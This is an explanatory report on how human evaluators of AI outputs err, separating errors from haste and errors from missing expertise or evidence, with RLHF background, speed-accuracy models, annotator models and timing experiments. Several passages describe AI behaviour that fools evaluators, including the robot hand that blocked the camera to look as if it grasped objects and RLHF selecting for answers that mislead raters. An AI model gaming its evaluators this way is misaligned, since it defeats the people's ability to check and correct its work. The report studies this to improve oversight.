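# Effort-limited and ability-limited errors in human evaluation of AI outputs

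## What the two kinds of evaluator error are

Developers use human judgments of AI outputs to train and test models. The people who make these judgments, called evaluators, decide things like whether an answer is true, whether a program works, or which of two replies is better. They make two kinds of error. An effort-limited error comes from haste or inattention, and the same person would correct it after a longer or more careful look. An ability-limited error would remain after as much checking as a developer could realistically pay for, because the evaluator does not know enough to recognise it or because no available evidence would settle the question. Paying for more hours therefore helps only with effort-limited errors. The distinction may also explain why evaluators' accuracy stops rising as they spend longer on each item.

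### How human judgments train and test models

The usual rating task is a comparison. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that the AI company Anthropic used. A crowdworker, someone who does small paid jobs through an online platform, chats with a model. At each turn the crowdworker picks the more helpful and honest of two replies, and the conversation continues from there. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that raters compare answers because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one.

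Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such choices to train a model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps. Developers first collect the choices. They then fit a reward model, a second model that scores any text, so that its scores predict what evaluators chose. In the version that Bai and colleagues built, if one reply scores Δ points above another, the predicted probability that people prefer it is $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, which is 50% when the scores are equal and 88% when the first reply scores two points higher. Finally, developers train the original model to produce replies that earn high scores.

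A few human judgments can shape a lot of behaviour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 human choices between pairs of video clips. The choices took a person less than an hour, while the robot practised for about 70 hours in simulation.

The same leverage makes false approvals, in which an evaluator judges a wrong output to be right, especially harmful. The reward model is fitted to the evaluator's choices without access to the truth, so a false approval raises the score of similar text. Optimisation then makes such text more common, while errors that evaluators catch earn low scores and become rarer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the remaining errors "will resemble those that humans do not spot". Selection by approval is enough to produce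 answers that mislead evaluators, even if nobody intends it.

Developers also use comparisons to test finished models, where a false approval makes a model look better than it is. But not every approval of a wrong answer is the evaluator's fault, because, as Lambert points out, the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong. To measure how often evaluators err, researchers therefore need a reference label, an answer they treat as correct and use to score each judgment.

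### The more-time test

An error is effort-limited if the same person, with the same tools, would correct it given more time. If the error would remain however long the person worked within a realistic budget, it is ability-limited.

Bai and colleagues report a clear example of effort-limited error. Their crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work. Anyone could have discovered this by trying the links, but the crowdworkers did little fact-checking, as the researchers had expected.

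Whether more time would fix an error depends on the evaluator's tools. For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), a study of whether people prefer truthful answers to flattering ones, researchers collected five judgments on each of 266 misconceptions and told the crowdworkers not to check facts against outside sources. A worker who did not know the truth about a misconception could not look it up, however much time they had. If the same worker had a search engine, many of the same mistakes would be effort-limited.

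Ability-limited errors have two causes. One is an expertise gap, where the evaluator lacks the knowledge or skill to recognise the error unaided. The other is an evidence gap, where the evaluator, however skilled, lacks access to the evidence that would settle the claim. Giving a specialist the same material and tools distinguishes the two. If the specialist catches the error, the first evaluator had an expertise gap, but if the specialist cannot settle the matter either, the cause is an evidence gap.

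Suppose that a patient who takes colchicine, a gout medicine, has just received a prescription for the antibiotic clarithromycin, and asks a model whether the two go together. The model's answer runs to four paragraphs and contains three errors:

- The opening paragraph advises stopping colchicine at the first sign of diarrhoea. The third advises continuing through any diarrhoea, since it will pass.
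- The second paragraph states that the two drugs do not interact.
- The last paragraph states that 2% of patients who take both report side effects, and credits the figure to a hospital group's unpublished dataset. Suppose that the true figure in that dataset is much higher.

The evaluator is a crowdworker without medical training who has ten minutes and may not consult outside sources.

Missing the contradiction is an effort-limited error. Both conflicting statements are in the text in ordinary English, so a hurried reader who missed the conflict would very probably see it on a slower reading.

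The statement about the interaction is dangerously wrong. *A Case of Colchicine Toxicity Presenting With Euglycemic Diabetic Ketoacidosis*, a clinical case report, explains that clarithromycin inhibits both the enzyme that breaks colchicine down (CYP3A4) and a transport protein that also handles it (P-glycoprotein), so colchicine accumulates. The report cites a study of 88 patients who received the two drugs together, of whom 10% died. *Colchicine in Coronary Artery Disease*, a review, also advises against the combination. The crowdworker can't deduce any of this from the model's answer, and the second paragraph would still look reasonable after rereading it for the full ten minutes or longer. A pharmacist would probably notice the error immediately, so it reflects an expertise gap. If the crowdworker could search the web, a few minutes might be enough to find the warning, and the error would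 then be effort-limited.

The pharmacist cannot check the statistic any better than the crowdworker can. An experienced pharmacist might suspect that 2% is too low, but there is an evidence gap, because only someone with access to the dataset could establish the number. A careful evaluator can still give the claim no credit, which is a sensible policy for sources that are not open to inspection. This does not amount to detecting the error, because the evaluator would discount a true figure from the same dataset just as heavily.

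Expertise also comes in degrees. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert judged physicians' and an early ChatGPT version's answers to 70 real questions about drug treatment from 2023. All three found factual mistakes more often in the chatbot's answers. An expertise gap therefore depends on both the evaluator and the particular error, and a junior evaluator may lack the expertise to catch some mistakes in a field but not others.

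### The pointing-out test

Another way to examine an error is to point it out and see whether the evaluator agrees. A crowdworker shown the two sentences about diarrhoea side by side will see the conflict at once. Agreement about the drug interaction is harder to interpret. A crowdworker told that clarithromycin raises colchicine levels may well agree, but might agree as readily with an invented warning about a harmless antibiotic. Agreement is informative only when the evaluator could tell a true correction from a false one. Simply asserting that the statistic is wrong doesn't help either the crowdworker or the pharmacist judge whether it is.

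The two tests agree in this example, but they can give different results because finding an error and recognising it are different tasks, and an evaluator only has to recognise an error that someone else points out. A contradiction involves two claims, and an answer with 40 claims has 780 pairs, which nobody checks one by one. A second reading may also miss the contradiction, because a reader who interpreted a sentence in a way that made it fit is inclined to interpret it that way again.

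*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) offers some evidence that evaluators do this. It examined how people score model outputs and found that they skimmed, filled in gaps in fluent answers, resolved contradictions on the model's behalf, and had trouble detecting logical contradictions. More time should help with the skimming, but it is less clear that it would help with filling gaps and resolving contradictions, which diligent readers also do.

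*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) more sharply separates knowing the subject from detecting errors. Its 195 American participants solved about 81% of the reasoning problems, but their accuracy was close to chance when they graded solutions with missing reasoning. People who can solve most such problems presumably know what a complete solution requires, so a lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the poor grading. But the participants also spent less time grading problems than solving them, so the result doesn't show that they would still have graded poorly with more time.

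When the two tests disagree, the more-time test determines the label. An error that an evaluator would accept as soon as it was pointed out, but would not find in any realistic amount of time, is ability-limited. In that case the evaluator knows the subject but lacks the skill to search for the error. The contradiction about diarrhoea is effort-limited because the answer is only four paragraphs long. If the same two sentences were eighty pages apart, the error might be ability-limited. The pointing-out test helps identify the remedy. An evaluator who overlooked a contradiction only needs to be shown the right passages, but one who missed the drug interaction also needs a reason to believe the correction.

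### An early version of the distinction

Parts of the distinction appeared early in research on RLHF. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) observed that feedback is less reliable when the person giving it lacks relevant knowledge, and that a person may know some parts of a task better than other parts. The workshop paper *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* lists knowledge gaps, limited resources and cognitive biases together as causes of unreliable feedback.

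The survey by Casper and colleagues gives the fullest early statement of this distinction. It labels each known problem with RLHF either "tractable" or "fundamental" and explains each label in an appendix. Four of the problems concern the difficulty of judging outputs, and the last column of the table below puts them in this report's terms.

| Problem | Label | Stated reason | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
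| Simple mistakes from limited time, attention or care | Tractable | Better working conditions and quality assurance can address them, though never remove them completely | Effort-limited |
| Evaluators see only part of the situation | Tractable | Developers can show evaluators all the information that the model had | Ability-limited (evidence gap) |
| People cannot judge performance on difficult tasks well | Fundamental | Human intelligence and cognitive capacity are limited | Ability-limited (expertise gap) |
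| Models can mislead people | Fundamental | Human fallibility cannot be fully overcome, least of all when training pushes against it | Either |

The top and third rows look very much like the split between effort and ability, but the survey's labels are defined differently. A problem is "fundamental" if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF, and "tractable" if better practice within RLHF could deal with it. Casper and colleagues say that this distinction is soft and that some cases, including careless mistakes, are marginal. Whether more time would help the evaluator is a separate question, and in the second row the answer doesn't match the label.

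The standard case for that row is a robot hand that OpenAI was training to grasp objects. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The evaluators' error was ability-limited, because watching the clip for longer would not have supplied the missing depth information. The problem was still tractable, because evaluators could estimate how far away the hand was once the researchers added thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

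That remedy, showing evaluators everything the model had, works for the robot because the simulation contains the positions of the hand and object. It doesn't help with the statistic in the medical example if the model never had the hospital's dataset. Expertise gaps are not always fundamental in the survey's sense, since a developer who replaces the crowdworker with a pharmacist is still doing RLHF. The appendix's reasoning concerns models that outperform people on complex tasks, where there may be no better-qualified person to hire.

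Casper and colleagues support the "fundamental" label for difficult tasks by citing a 2022 experiment in which evaluators of machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time. This is suggestive, but evaluators who are allowed unlimited time may not use much of it. One who stops after five minutes may still be making effort-limited errors.

### Relative to what budget?

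One objection is that the boundary between the two kinds of error moves. The crowdworker could take a pharmacy degree and come back several years later to correct the second paragraph. Given enough time, then, the drug error is effort-limited, and "ability" is just a name for effort that nobody has put in. The same problem arises in less extreme cases. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) notes that a check that takes a specialist minutes can take a beginner days, and that a researcher trained in a different field may not manage it at all. No natural point on that scale separates effort from ability.

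The objection is correct. The distinction is always relative to a stated budget. An experiment could test the claim that an error is ability-limited at ten minutes per answer without outside sources, but not the claim that it is ability-limited with no budget specified. The definition also holds the evaluator fixed, so a crowdworker with a pharmacy degree counts as a different evaluator from one without.

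In practice, the number of judgments developers need limits the time they can budget for each one. Bai and colleagues collected roughly 160,000 comparisons, which would take about 27,000 hours at ten minutes each. At a 40-hour week each, they would take 6.4 million hours, or about 3,200 working years. A developer might spend a week on one very important answer, and that would be long enough to close many expertise gaps. For the rest, those gaps would remain and limit how accurate the evaluators could be.

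The objection has much less force against evidence gaps. Study gradually narrows an expertise gap, and years of it may close the gap entirely. But the pharmacy degree wouldn't help the crowdworker check the hospital's figure. A copy of the dataset would, but the hospital controls who can get one.

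## Models of how accuracy grows with checking time

The psychologists Donald Norman and Daniel Bobrow (1975) are usually credited with a similar distinction for mental tasks in general. *Resource Allocation Theory*, a course handout (Smith, 2003), summarises their paper. A process is resource-limited as long as more resources, such as processing effort or memory capacity, would improve performance. It is data-limited once a person has done all the processing that can help, so that performance depends on the quality of the data.

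Norman and Bobrow plotted performance against resources and called the curve the performance-resource function. Nothing happens until resources reach a minimum. Performance then jumps to a base level and climbs. It may level off until there are enough resources for a further stage, and then climb again. Eventually the process becomes data-limited, and the curve stays flat. Norman and Bobrow thought that most processes have both a resource-limited and a data-limited region.

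Accuracy can level off temporarily and then rise again with more checking time, so a plateau is evidence of a ceiling only up to the longest checking time tested. For example, an evaluator who checks a program by reading it may catch no more bugs in twenty minutes than in ten, but an hour might be long enough to write and run some tests, which would catch more.

Navon and Gopher (1977), in *On the Economy of the Human Processing System*, found the term "data" too narrow because it seems to mean only what is in front of the person. They widened it to cover the task, the surroundings, and the person's own skill and practice. Their example is someone counting the roosters and hens in a barnyard. The light and the person's skill at telling a rooster from a hen both limit the count, but the person can choose how much attention to give it. In the terms used for evaluators, bad light is an evidence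 gap and trouble telling the birds apart is an expertise gap.

In both papers, performance depends on resources rather than time. Extra checking time adds resources only if the evaluator uses that time. Accuracy can therefore stop rising with time while the evaluator is still resource-limited in Norman and Bobrow's sense.

### The speed-accuracy curve

Experimental psychologists have measured how accuracy grows with time, mostly in tasks that last a few seconds. They commonly fit an equation that *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer* credits to the psychologist Wickelgren:

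$$d'(t) = \lambda\,(1 - e^{-\beta(t-\delta)}) \text{ for } t > \delta, \text{ and } 0 \text{ before that}$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $t$ is the time that the person has had before answering.
- $d'$ ("d-prime") is accuracy, measured as how well the person tells two kinds of item apart. For an evaluator it is $z(\text{share of wrong outputs rejected}) - z(\text{share of right outputs rejected})$, where $z$ turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. An evaluator who rejects 84% of wrong outputs and 16% of right ones has a $d'$ of about 2. One who rejects 84% of both has a $d'$ of 0.
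- $\delta$, the intercept, is the time at which performance first rises above chance.
- $\beta$, the rate, sets how quickly accuracy then approaches its ceiling.
- $\lambda$, the asymptote, is the ceiling.
- $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718.

Accuracy reaches 63% of the ceiling at time $\delta + 1/\beta$, and 95% at about $\delta + 3/\beta$.

Johns, Matsuki and Van Dyke (2015), in *Poor readers' retrieval mechanism*, fitted the curve to judgments from 22 young people who listened to sentences and decided whether they were acceptable ("The book ripped") or not ("The book laughed"). With these short sentences, the ceiling was a $d'$ of 2.69, and listeners reached 63% of it after about two and a half seconds. The ceiling fell to 1.48 when one clause separated the noun from the verb, and to 0.83 when two did. Listeners who had trouble with the longest sentences would not have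 done much better with a few more seconds.

Experiments like this one control the time. *Hierarchical structure and memory mechanisms in agreement attraction* (Franck and Wagers, 2020) describes a version in which a signal comes between about 100 and 3,000 milliseconds after the item, and the participant has to answer then. Response times are much harder to interpret when people choose them for themselves. A slow, accurate person may be highly able or just cautious, so neither speed nor accuracy alone measures ability, as *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* points out.

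Two fingerprint studies show the difference between correlating time with accuracy and measuring the effect of extra time. In a memory task, *The effect of fingerprint expertise on visual short-term memory* found that novices who took longer were more accurate (a correlation of 0.49), while speed and accuracy were almost unrelated among experts (0.07). Of the two studies, only Thompson and Tangen (2014), *The Nature of Expertise in Fingerprint Matching*, measured the effect of extra time, by setting the time in a task that involved matching prints side by side. Experts gained the most, as going from 2 seconds to 60 raised accuracy by 19.5% for 20 qualified examiners and by 6.8% for 20 undergraduates. The results don't contradict each other, because the tasks differ and the weak correlation among experts doesn't show that they gain nothing from more time.

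Applied to someone who reviews AI outputs, the parameters separate effort, expertise and evidence fairly well:

| What the evaluator gets | Main effect | Possible further effect |
|---|---|---|
| More time or more reason to try | Larger $t$, on the same curve | Higher $\beta$, if the evaluator also concentrates harder |
| More expertise | Higher $\lambda$ | Higher $\beta$, because checks take less time |
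| Missing evidence | Higher $\lambda$ | Higher $\delta$, because there is more to read first |

Psychological research supports the top row. According to *The samplr package*, people take longer when instructions or incentives emphasise accuracy, and a standard model of decisions explains this mainly by how much information they require before they answer and partly by how fast they gather it.

Expertise is more complicated because it can change both the ceiling, $\lambda$, and the rate, $\beta$. The pharmacist has a higher $\lambda$ than the crowdworker on the drug interaction, while a specialist who makes the same checks as a beginner, only faster, has a higher $\beta$. Which matters more probably depends on the task. Johns and colleagues found that listeners with better reading ability, measured by vocabulary, had higher ceilings but no detectable advantage in rate or intercept, though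 they advise caution about the result on speed. In Thompson and Tangen's experiment, experts were already far better than novices after two seconds at rejecting prints that looked alike but came from different people. The experts might have a higher rate, but a higher ceiling alone would also raise the curve at every time after the intercept, and two viewing times are too few to estimate three parameters.

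### A ceiling from a mixture of errors

The equation describes a ceiling without explaining it. A simple mixture of effort-limited and ability-limited errors is enough to produce one.

Take 100 wrong outputs. Sixty contain errors that a particular evaluator can find, and the chance of having found any one of them after $t$ minutes is $1 - e^{-t/5}$. The other 40 contain errors that this evaluator cannot find. The expected number of catches is then

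$$C(t) = 60\,(1 - e^{-t/5})$$

This has the same form as the speed-accuracy curve, with catches in place of $d'$, a ceiling of 60, a rate of 1/5 per minute and no initial delay.

| Minutes per output | Wrong outputs caught | Wrong outputs that survive | Share of survivors that are ability-limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 40% |
| 5 | 38 | 62 | 64% |
| 10 | 52 | 48 | 83% |
| 20 | 59 | 41 | 97% |
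| 40 | 60 | 40 | Almost 100% |

After a ten-minute review, about 48 wrong outputs remain undetected. The evaluator could have caught 8 of them with more time, and the other 40 are ability-limited. A second ten minutes catches only about 7 more. Most of the original errors were effort-limited, but most of the false approvals are ability-limited because review removes only effort-limited errors.

A second review can distinguish a mixture from random lapses. Suppose instead that all 100 errors were equally easy to find, and that any ten-minute review had a 52% chance of catching each one, regardless of what earlier reviews had missed. The first review would again catch 52, so it could not distinguish the two cases. A second would catch about 25 of the remaining 48, compared with 7 under the mixture.

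The calculation assumes that each wrong output has one error and that the evaluator rejects the output on finding it. It also assumes that the evaluator never rejects a right output and works at a steady pace, and that the reference labels are correct. Finally, it assumes that all findable errors are equally hard to find, and that the evaluator has about an 18% chance of finding a remaining one in the next minute, however long they have already looked.

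The least realistic assumption is that errors divide sharply into findable and unfindable. Suppose the evaluator could find the 40 difficult errors, but needed an average of 500 minutes for each. Forty minutes of review would then catch 63 wrong outputs instead of 60, a difference few experiments could detect. A plateau can therefore show only that evaluators find the remaining errors too slowly to matter within the budget, not that they would never find them. This matters less than it may seem, because the definition of an ability-limited error already refers to a budget.

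A single time limit is a poor way to compare experts with novices. In reviewing the same 100 outputs, one expert might work twice as fast as the original evaluator but be able to find only the same 60 errors, while another might work at the original pace but be able to find 80. After five minutes, the original evaluator would have caught 38 errors, the fast expert 52 and the more knowledgeable expert 51. After 40 minutes, the totals would be 60, 60 and 80. The two experts look almost identical at five minutes, even though the original evaluator could match the fast expert just by taking longer.

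### When checking stops paying

Evaluators may also stop before they reach their ceiling. *Speed versus accuracy instructions in the response time concealed information test* explains that, because gathering information takes time, it makes sense to gather only enough for an acceptable level of certainty. Navon and Gopher likewise allow that people may aim below their best possible performance because a lower level is worth more to them overall.

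*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates when someone checking AI drafts should stop. It uses the same kind of detection curve, $1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$, where $V$ is the minutes spent checking and $\kappa$ is the average time needed to find an error that is there. Lijo took the formula from B. O. Koopman's work on search for the US Navy in the 1940s. It fits a searcher who looks steadily without any idea where the target is.

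Let $q$ be the chance that a draft contains an error, $R$ the minutes needed to repair an error that the checker finds, and $c$ the minutes that an error costs later if it escapes. Each error found saves $c - R$ minutes. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute on average:

$$\frac{q\,e^{-V/\kappa}\,(c - R)}{\kappa} > 1$$

The left side shrinks as checking continues, because an error that is there would probably have turned up by now. Setting it equal to 1 gives the best stopping time:

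$$V^* = \kappa \ln\frac{q}{q^\dagger}, \quad \text{where } q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{c - R}$$

If $q$ is below $q^\dagger$, checking isn't worth starting. Lijo's example sets $\kappa$ at 5 minutes, $R$ at 10 and $c$ at 600, which makes $q^\dagger$ about 0.85%. When one draft in ten is wrong, the checker should stop after about 12 minutes, having found 92% of the errors. The other 8% are all effort-limited, since every error in the model is findable, but accuracy would still level off.

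Too much trust lowers that level. A checker who wrongly believed that only 1% of these drafts contained errors would stop within a minute and miss about 85% of the errors. Ability limits can also make it best to stop earlier. If the checker knew that they could not find 40% of the errors, the best stopping time would fall to about 10 minutes, because each minute of checking would find fewer errors.

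Lijo tested parts of the model in an experiment on AI reviewers, not people. A Claude model checked short financial briefs written by another Claude model. Some of the briefs contained a planted error in one of nine figures, and the reviewer could look up the company accounts one line at a time. With 0, 1, 3 and 9 lookups, it caught 0%, 32%, 48% and 100% of the planted errors. An exponential curve fitted these results better than a straight line did, but it still implied about 62% at three lookups, compared with the observed 48%. Under the formula, the reviewer should adjust its effort gradually, but when it could choose, it nearly always made either no lookups or all nine.

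The experiment's analysis of missed errors is more useful for research on people. Lijo told the reviewer that 3% of the drafts were wrong when the true rate was 30%. The reviewer then made about seven fewer lookups per brief than when it knew the true rate, and it missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none. According to the logs, the reviewer corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed the error, and all 16 misses came from reviews where it never opened such a line.

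Researchers could likewise log which sources human evaluators open. If an evaluator misses an error without opening the relevant source, the miss might be effort-limited, although someone without expertise may not know which source is relevant. If the evaluator read the right passage carefully and still approved the output, the miss suggests a lack of expertise. Researchers can test for early stopping more directly by setting the review time themselves or raising the cost of a mistake, as experiments with payment do. If evaluators then catch more errors, they had been stopping before they reached their maximum accuracy.

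### Other explanations of a plateau

Requiring a longer review doesn't guarantee a better one, because evaluators get tired. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, name exhaustion and lack of expertise as common causes of bad labels. Fatigue alone can limit the share of errors found. If an evaluator had the ability to find every error and started at the rate in the mixture example, but that rate halved every seven minutes, they would never find more than about 87% of the errors, however long the review lasted. To detect fatigue, researchers could split the same total time across two days, or randomise the order of the outputs and compare accuracy early and late in a session. Rest should help evaluators catch errors they missed because they were tired, but not errors they lack the knowledge to recognise.

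Evaluators may also commit to a verdict too early. *Fast and slow errors* describes a common view of decision-making in which people deliberate until they are certain enough and then commit. An evaluator who approves an answer after two minutes might spend the next 18 rereading it while already believing it is correct. If the approval was wrong, the error may remain despite the extra time, even though the evaluator has the knowledge and evidence to correct it. The error is still effort-limited in the sense that the evaluator would correct it by reconsidering the question with an open mind.

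A break reduces the effects of both early commitment and fatigue, so it can't distinguish between them alone. Fatigue affects any output reviewed late in a session, even one the evaluator has never seen, while early commitment affects only outputs the evaluator already has a view on. A more direct test would give all evaluators 20 minutes and ask a random half for a provisional verdict after two minutes. If that half catches fewer errors by the end, early verdicts contribute to missed errors.

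Errors in the reference labels lower the ceiling without any mistake by the evaluator. If 5% of the labels on a set of true-or-false questions are wrong, someone who answers every question correctly will score 95%. More generally, if a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong at random, an evaluator whose true accuracy is $a$ will on average score

$$a(1 - \varepsilon) + (1 - a)\varepsilon$$

so with 5% wrong labels a true accuracy of 90% looks like 86%. One sign of bad labels is that careful evaluators increasingly agree with each other, and against the label, as they get more time. But people who share a misconception could do the same. Someone with better evidence has to recheck the disputed items, and some undisputed ones too, because the label and the evaluators may be wrong together.

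Planting errors avoids part of this difficulty because researchers know those outputs are wrong, but the outputs they treat as clean may still contain other errors. Missed errors do less damage to comparisons between groups. Lijo notes that an audit that misses the same share of errors in both groups will make the difference between them look smaller but can't create one.

More time can also lead evaluators to reject outputs that are right. Suppose an evaluator judges 100 wrong outputs and 100 right ones. Going from 10 to 20 minutes raises the number of wrong outputs caught from 52 to 59, as in the mixture, but also raises the number of right outputs rejected from 5 to 12. Overall accuracy stays at 73.5%, so the accuracy curve is flat even though the evaluator finds more errors. The $d'$ score falls from about 1.7 to 1.4 because the extra rejections are split evenly between wrong and right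 outputs, while the earlier ones were mostly of wrong outputs.

Researchers can detect this by reporting catches and false alarms separately for each review time. They should also ask evaluators to say where the error is, since an evaluator who has become generally suspicious will reject some wrong outputs for the wrong reasons. However, false alarms don't necessarily count against the ability explanation. Johns and colleagues discuss a memory experiment in which less able participants had a lower ceiling because they more often falsely recognised words from the previous list. An evaluator with too little expertise might similarly reject true statements because they sound odd.

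The ability explanation is most convincing when evaluators are rested, the experimenter sets the checking time, rechecking has confirmed the labels, and evaluators given more time catch no more errors and raise no more false alarms. It also predicts that more errors will be caught once a specialist takes over or the missing evidence becomes available, depending on whether the evaluators lacked expertise or evidence.

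### What labels can reveal about annotators

Developers usually have much less information than this. A typical dataset records who chose which answer, but an evaluator who was careless and one who lacked the ability to judge the answers can leave identical records. Two recent models of annotators, the people who label such data, show why.

Liu and colleagues treat error as a matter of commitment. With probability $\eta$, the annotator considers a pair of replies carefully. Otherwise the annotator picks one at random. If a careful annotator would prefer the first reply with probability $p$, the chance that this annotator chooses it is

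$$\eta p + \frac{1 - \eta}{2}$$

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, attribute annotators' errors to their level of expertise. They give each annotator a fixed reliability, here written $r$, and estimate it while training a language model on the labels. With $K$ possible labels, an annotator gives a particular label with probability $rP + (1 - r)/K$, where $P$ is the probability that the language model assigns to that label.

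The two formulas differ only in the names of their symbols. Suppose the weight is 0.6 and the questions have clear answers, so the annotator is right 80% of the time. This could be because the annotator knows every answer but guesses on 40% of the questions out of boredom, or because the annotator tries hard on every question but has no idea about 40% of them. Any given set of labels is equally likely in either case, so collecting more labels of the same kind will never distinguish the two.

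Asking the annotator to label some items twice doesn't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues propose this as a check on commitment, and in their model the two labels agree with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1 - g)}{2}$$

where $g$ is the chance that even a careful annotator is in effect guessing the second time. Only the product $\eta(1 - g)$ affects the result. An annotator who is careful 60% of the time and never guesses when careful ($\eta = 0.6$, $g = 0$) agrees with their earlier labels 80% of the time. So does one who is always careful but often unsure ($\eta = 1$, $g = 0.4$). Liu and colleagues assume that $g$ is small, which is reasonable when the question is which of two replies someone prefers. It is much less reasonable when the annotator has to judge a factual claim outside their field.

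A firm misconception is even harder to detect. An annotator who is sure that clarithromycin and colchicine don't interact will give the same wrong answer both times and pass the consistency check. Both models represent unreliability as random guessing, so neither describes this annotator well. However, Ghiasvand and colleagues found in simulations that their method still helped when errors were systematic.

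Comparing annotators with an expert reveals misconceptions but not how often the annotators are careful. In Liu and colleagues' model, annotator and expert agree with probability $(1 + \bar{c}\eta)/2$, where $\eta$ is the probability that the annotator is careful and $\bar{c}$ measures how closely the annotator's careful judgments match the expert's. An agreement rate of 75% could come from an annotator who shares the expert's judgment and is careful half the time, or from one who is always careful but whose judgment matches the expert's only half as closely. A developer would therefore have to know $\bar{c}$ to calculate $\eta$ from the agreement rate.

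Ghiasvand and colleagues describe two older, more detailed models. One, by Dawid and Skene (1979), estimates how often each annotator confuses each pair of categories. The other, by Whitehill and colleagues (2009), adds the difficulty of each item. One version of Ghiasvand and colleagues' own model also lets reliability differ between tasks. An annotator who does well on film reviews and badly on medical questions probably lacks medical expertise, but a knowledgeable annotator in a hurry could show the same pattern, because medical questions take longer to check.

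Ghiasvand and colleagues' method gives less weight to unreliable annotators, whatever made them unreliable. On three sets of real crowdsourced labels, it beat the strongest alternative by an average of 2.9 percentage points. But a developer deciding whether to pay for more checking time or for a specialist needs to know why annotators make errors, which requires data on the same annotator working under different time limits.

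Suppose an annotator has a weight of 0.6 and an accuracy of 80% with one minute per question, and accuracy rises to 95% with five minutes on similar questions. The weight is now 0.9, so the annotator guesses on 10% of questions instead of 40%. At least three quarters of the original guessing was therefore effort-limited. If accuracy had stayed at 80%, the guessing might reflect a lack of ability, but it might also come from fatigue, committing to an answer early or not using the extra four minutes.

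## Experiments that give evaluators more time or more reason to try

Some research on reading comprehension comes close to this kind of experiment. In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) wrote questions about long passages and had one pool of 45 crowdworkers answer them, both with a 45-second limit and with no limit. Other researchers have controlled how long people could look at news headlines or medical scans. Still others did not change the time but paid more for good work.

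### Reading against the clock

The passages in QuALITY were mostly science-fiction stories and magazine articles of 1,500 to 6,000 words, and each question had four possible answers. In the timed version, workers first read the question and the options without a time limit. The passage then appeared for 40 seconds, which was long enough to skim it or search for a keyword, and they had 5 more seconds to choose. They were right 48.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In the untimed version, workers read the whole passage before answering, and they agreed with the reference label 91.2% of the time.

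The second figure is a little high, because the untimed workers were partly graded against their own answers and the hardest questions to label were left out. Pang and colleagues took the reference label from a majority vote of these workers and the question's writer, then dropped the 12% of questions that had no majority answer or that most workers found ambiguous or unanswerable. For a cleaner estimate, they brought in workers who had not influenced the labels, and the majority vote of three such workers was right on 93.5% of 367 questions. A majority is usually more accurate than its individual members. If the three made mistakes independently, an individual accuracy of about 85% would produce that result, which is still far above 48.2%.

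The clearest evidence that the timed errors were effort-limited comes from the hard questions, which Pang and colleagues defined as those that most of a question's five timed workers got wrong. Timed accuracy on these questions was therefore at most 40%, but the new untimed workers' majority vote was right on 89.1% of them.

Carelessness doesn't explain the low timed scores. A single keyword search could answer some of the timed questions, such as who spoke a particular line, and workers got 83.8% of those right. Timed accuracy on the real questions also rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last. The time limit was the same throughout, so workers had probably learned to search faster, although Pang and colleagues also removed some inaccurate workers along the way.

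QuALITY is a favourable case for extra time, because the passage contains all the evidence needed to answer the question and a careful reader needs little or no expertise to understand it. The two versions differed in pay as well as time, with a bonus of 50 cents per right answer in the untimed version and 20 cents in the timed one. Workers in the untimed version spent 50 to 60 minutes on a passage with 20 questions, which is only about three minutes per question including the reading. A comparison of two conditions can't show where accuracy stops improving with time, or whether six minutes per question would have removed the remaining errors.

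### Judging headlines in seconds

Judging whether a headline is true is more like checking a model's factual claims, because the headline may not contain the information needed to decide. In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) showed 16 political headlines, some real and some fabricated, to 1,012 people online. About 600 judged each headline twice, first within seven seconds while holding a pattern of dots in memory, then with no time limit and nothing to memorise. The others judged each headline once, with no time limit.

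When people answered a second time, they accepted fewer false headlines and about as many true ones. Bago and colleagues' estimates imply that the odds of accepting a false headline fell by about a third. The second screen showed the same headline as the first, so people were correcting mistakes they already had the means to correct. They did this equally for headlines that suited their politics and headlines that didn't. But people no longer had a memory task when they gave their second answer, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of having more time.

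Comparing the two groups tests for early commitment, in which people keep a hasty first verdict even after reviewing it. When a headline went against their politics, people who had already given a quick answer ended up less accurate than people who answered only once, accepting more of the false headlines and fewer of the true ones. A pre-test with 623 people found a similar effect for politically neutral headlines, but there was none for headlines that agreed with people's politics. Asking evaluators for a quick first impression may, at least in some cases, reduce what they gain from a longer look.

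Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, left out the memory task and randomly gave 760 people either six seconds per headline or unlimited time. Everyone judged 32 headlines, half of them true, and earned five pence for each correct judgment. Accuracy was 69.6% with the limit and 72.7% without it. Estimated $d'$, a measure of how well people tell true items from false ones, was 1.17 with the limit and 1.44 without it. People's readiness to call a headline true hardly differed between the groups, so those with more time weren't just rejecting more headlines.

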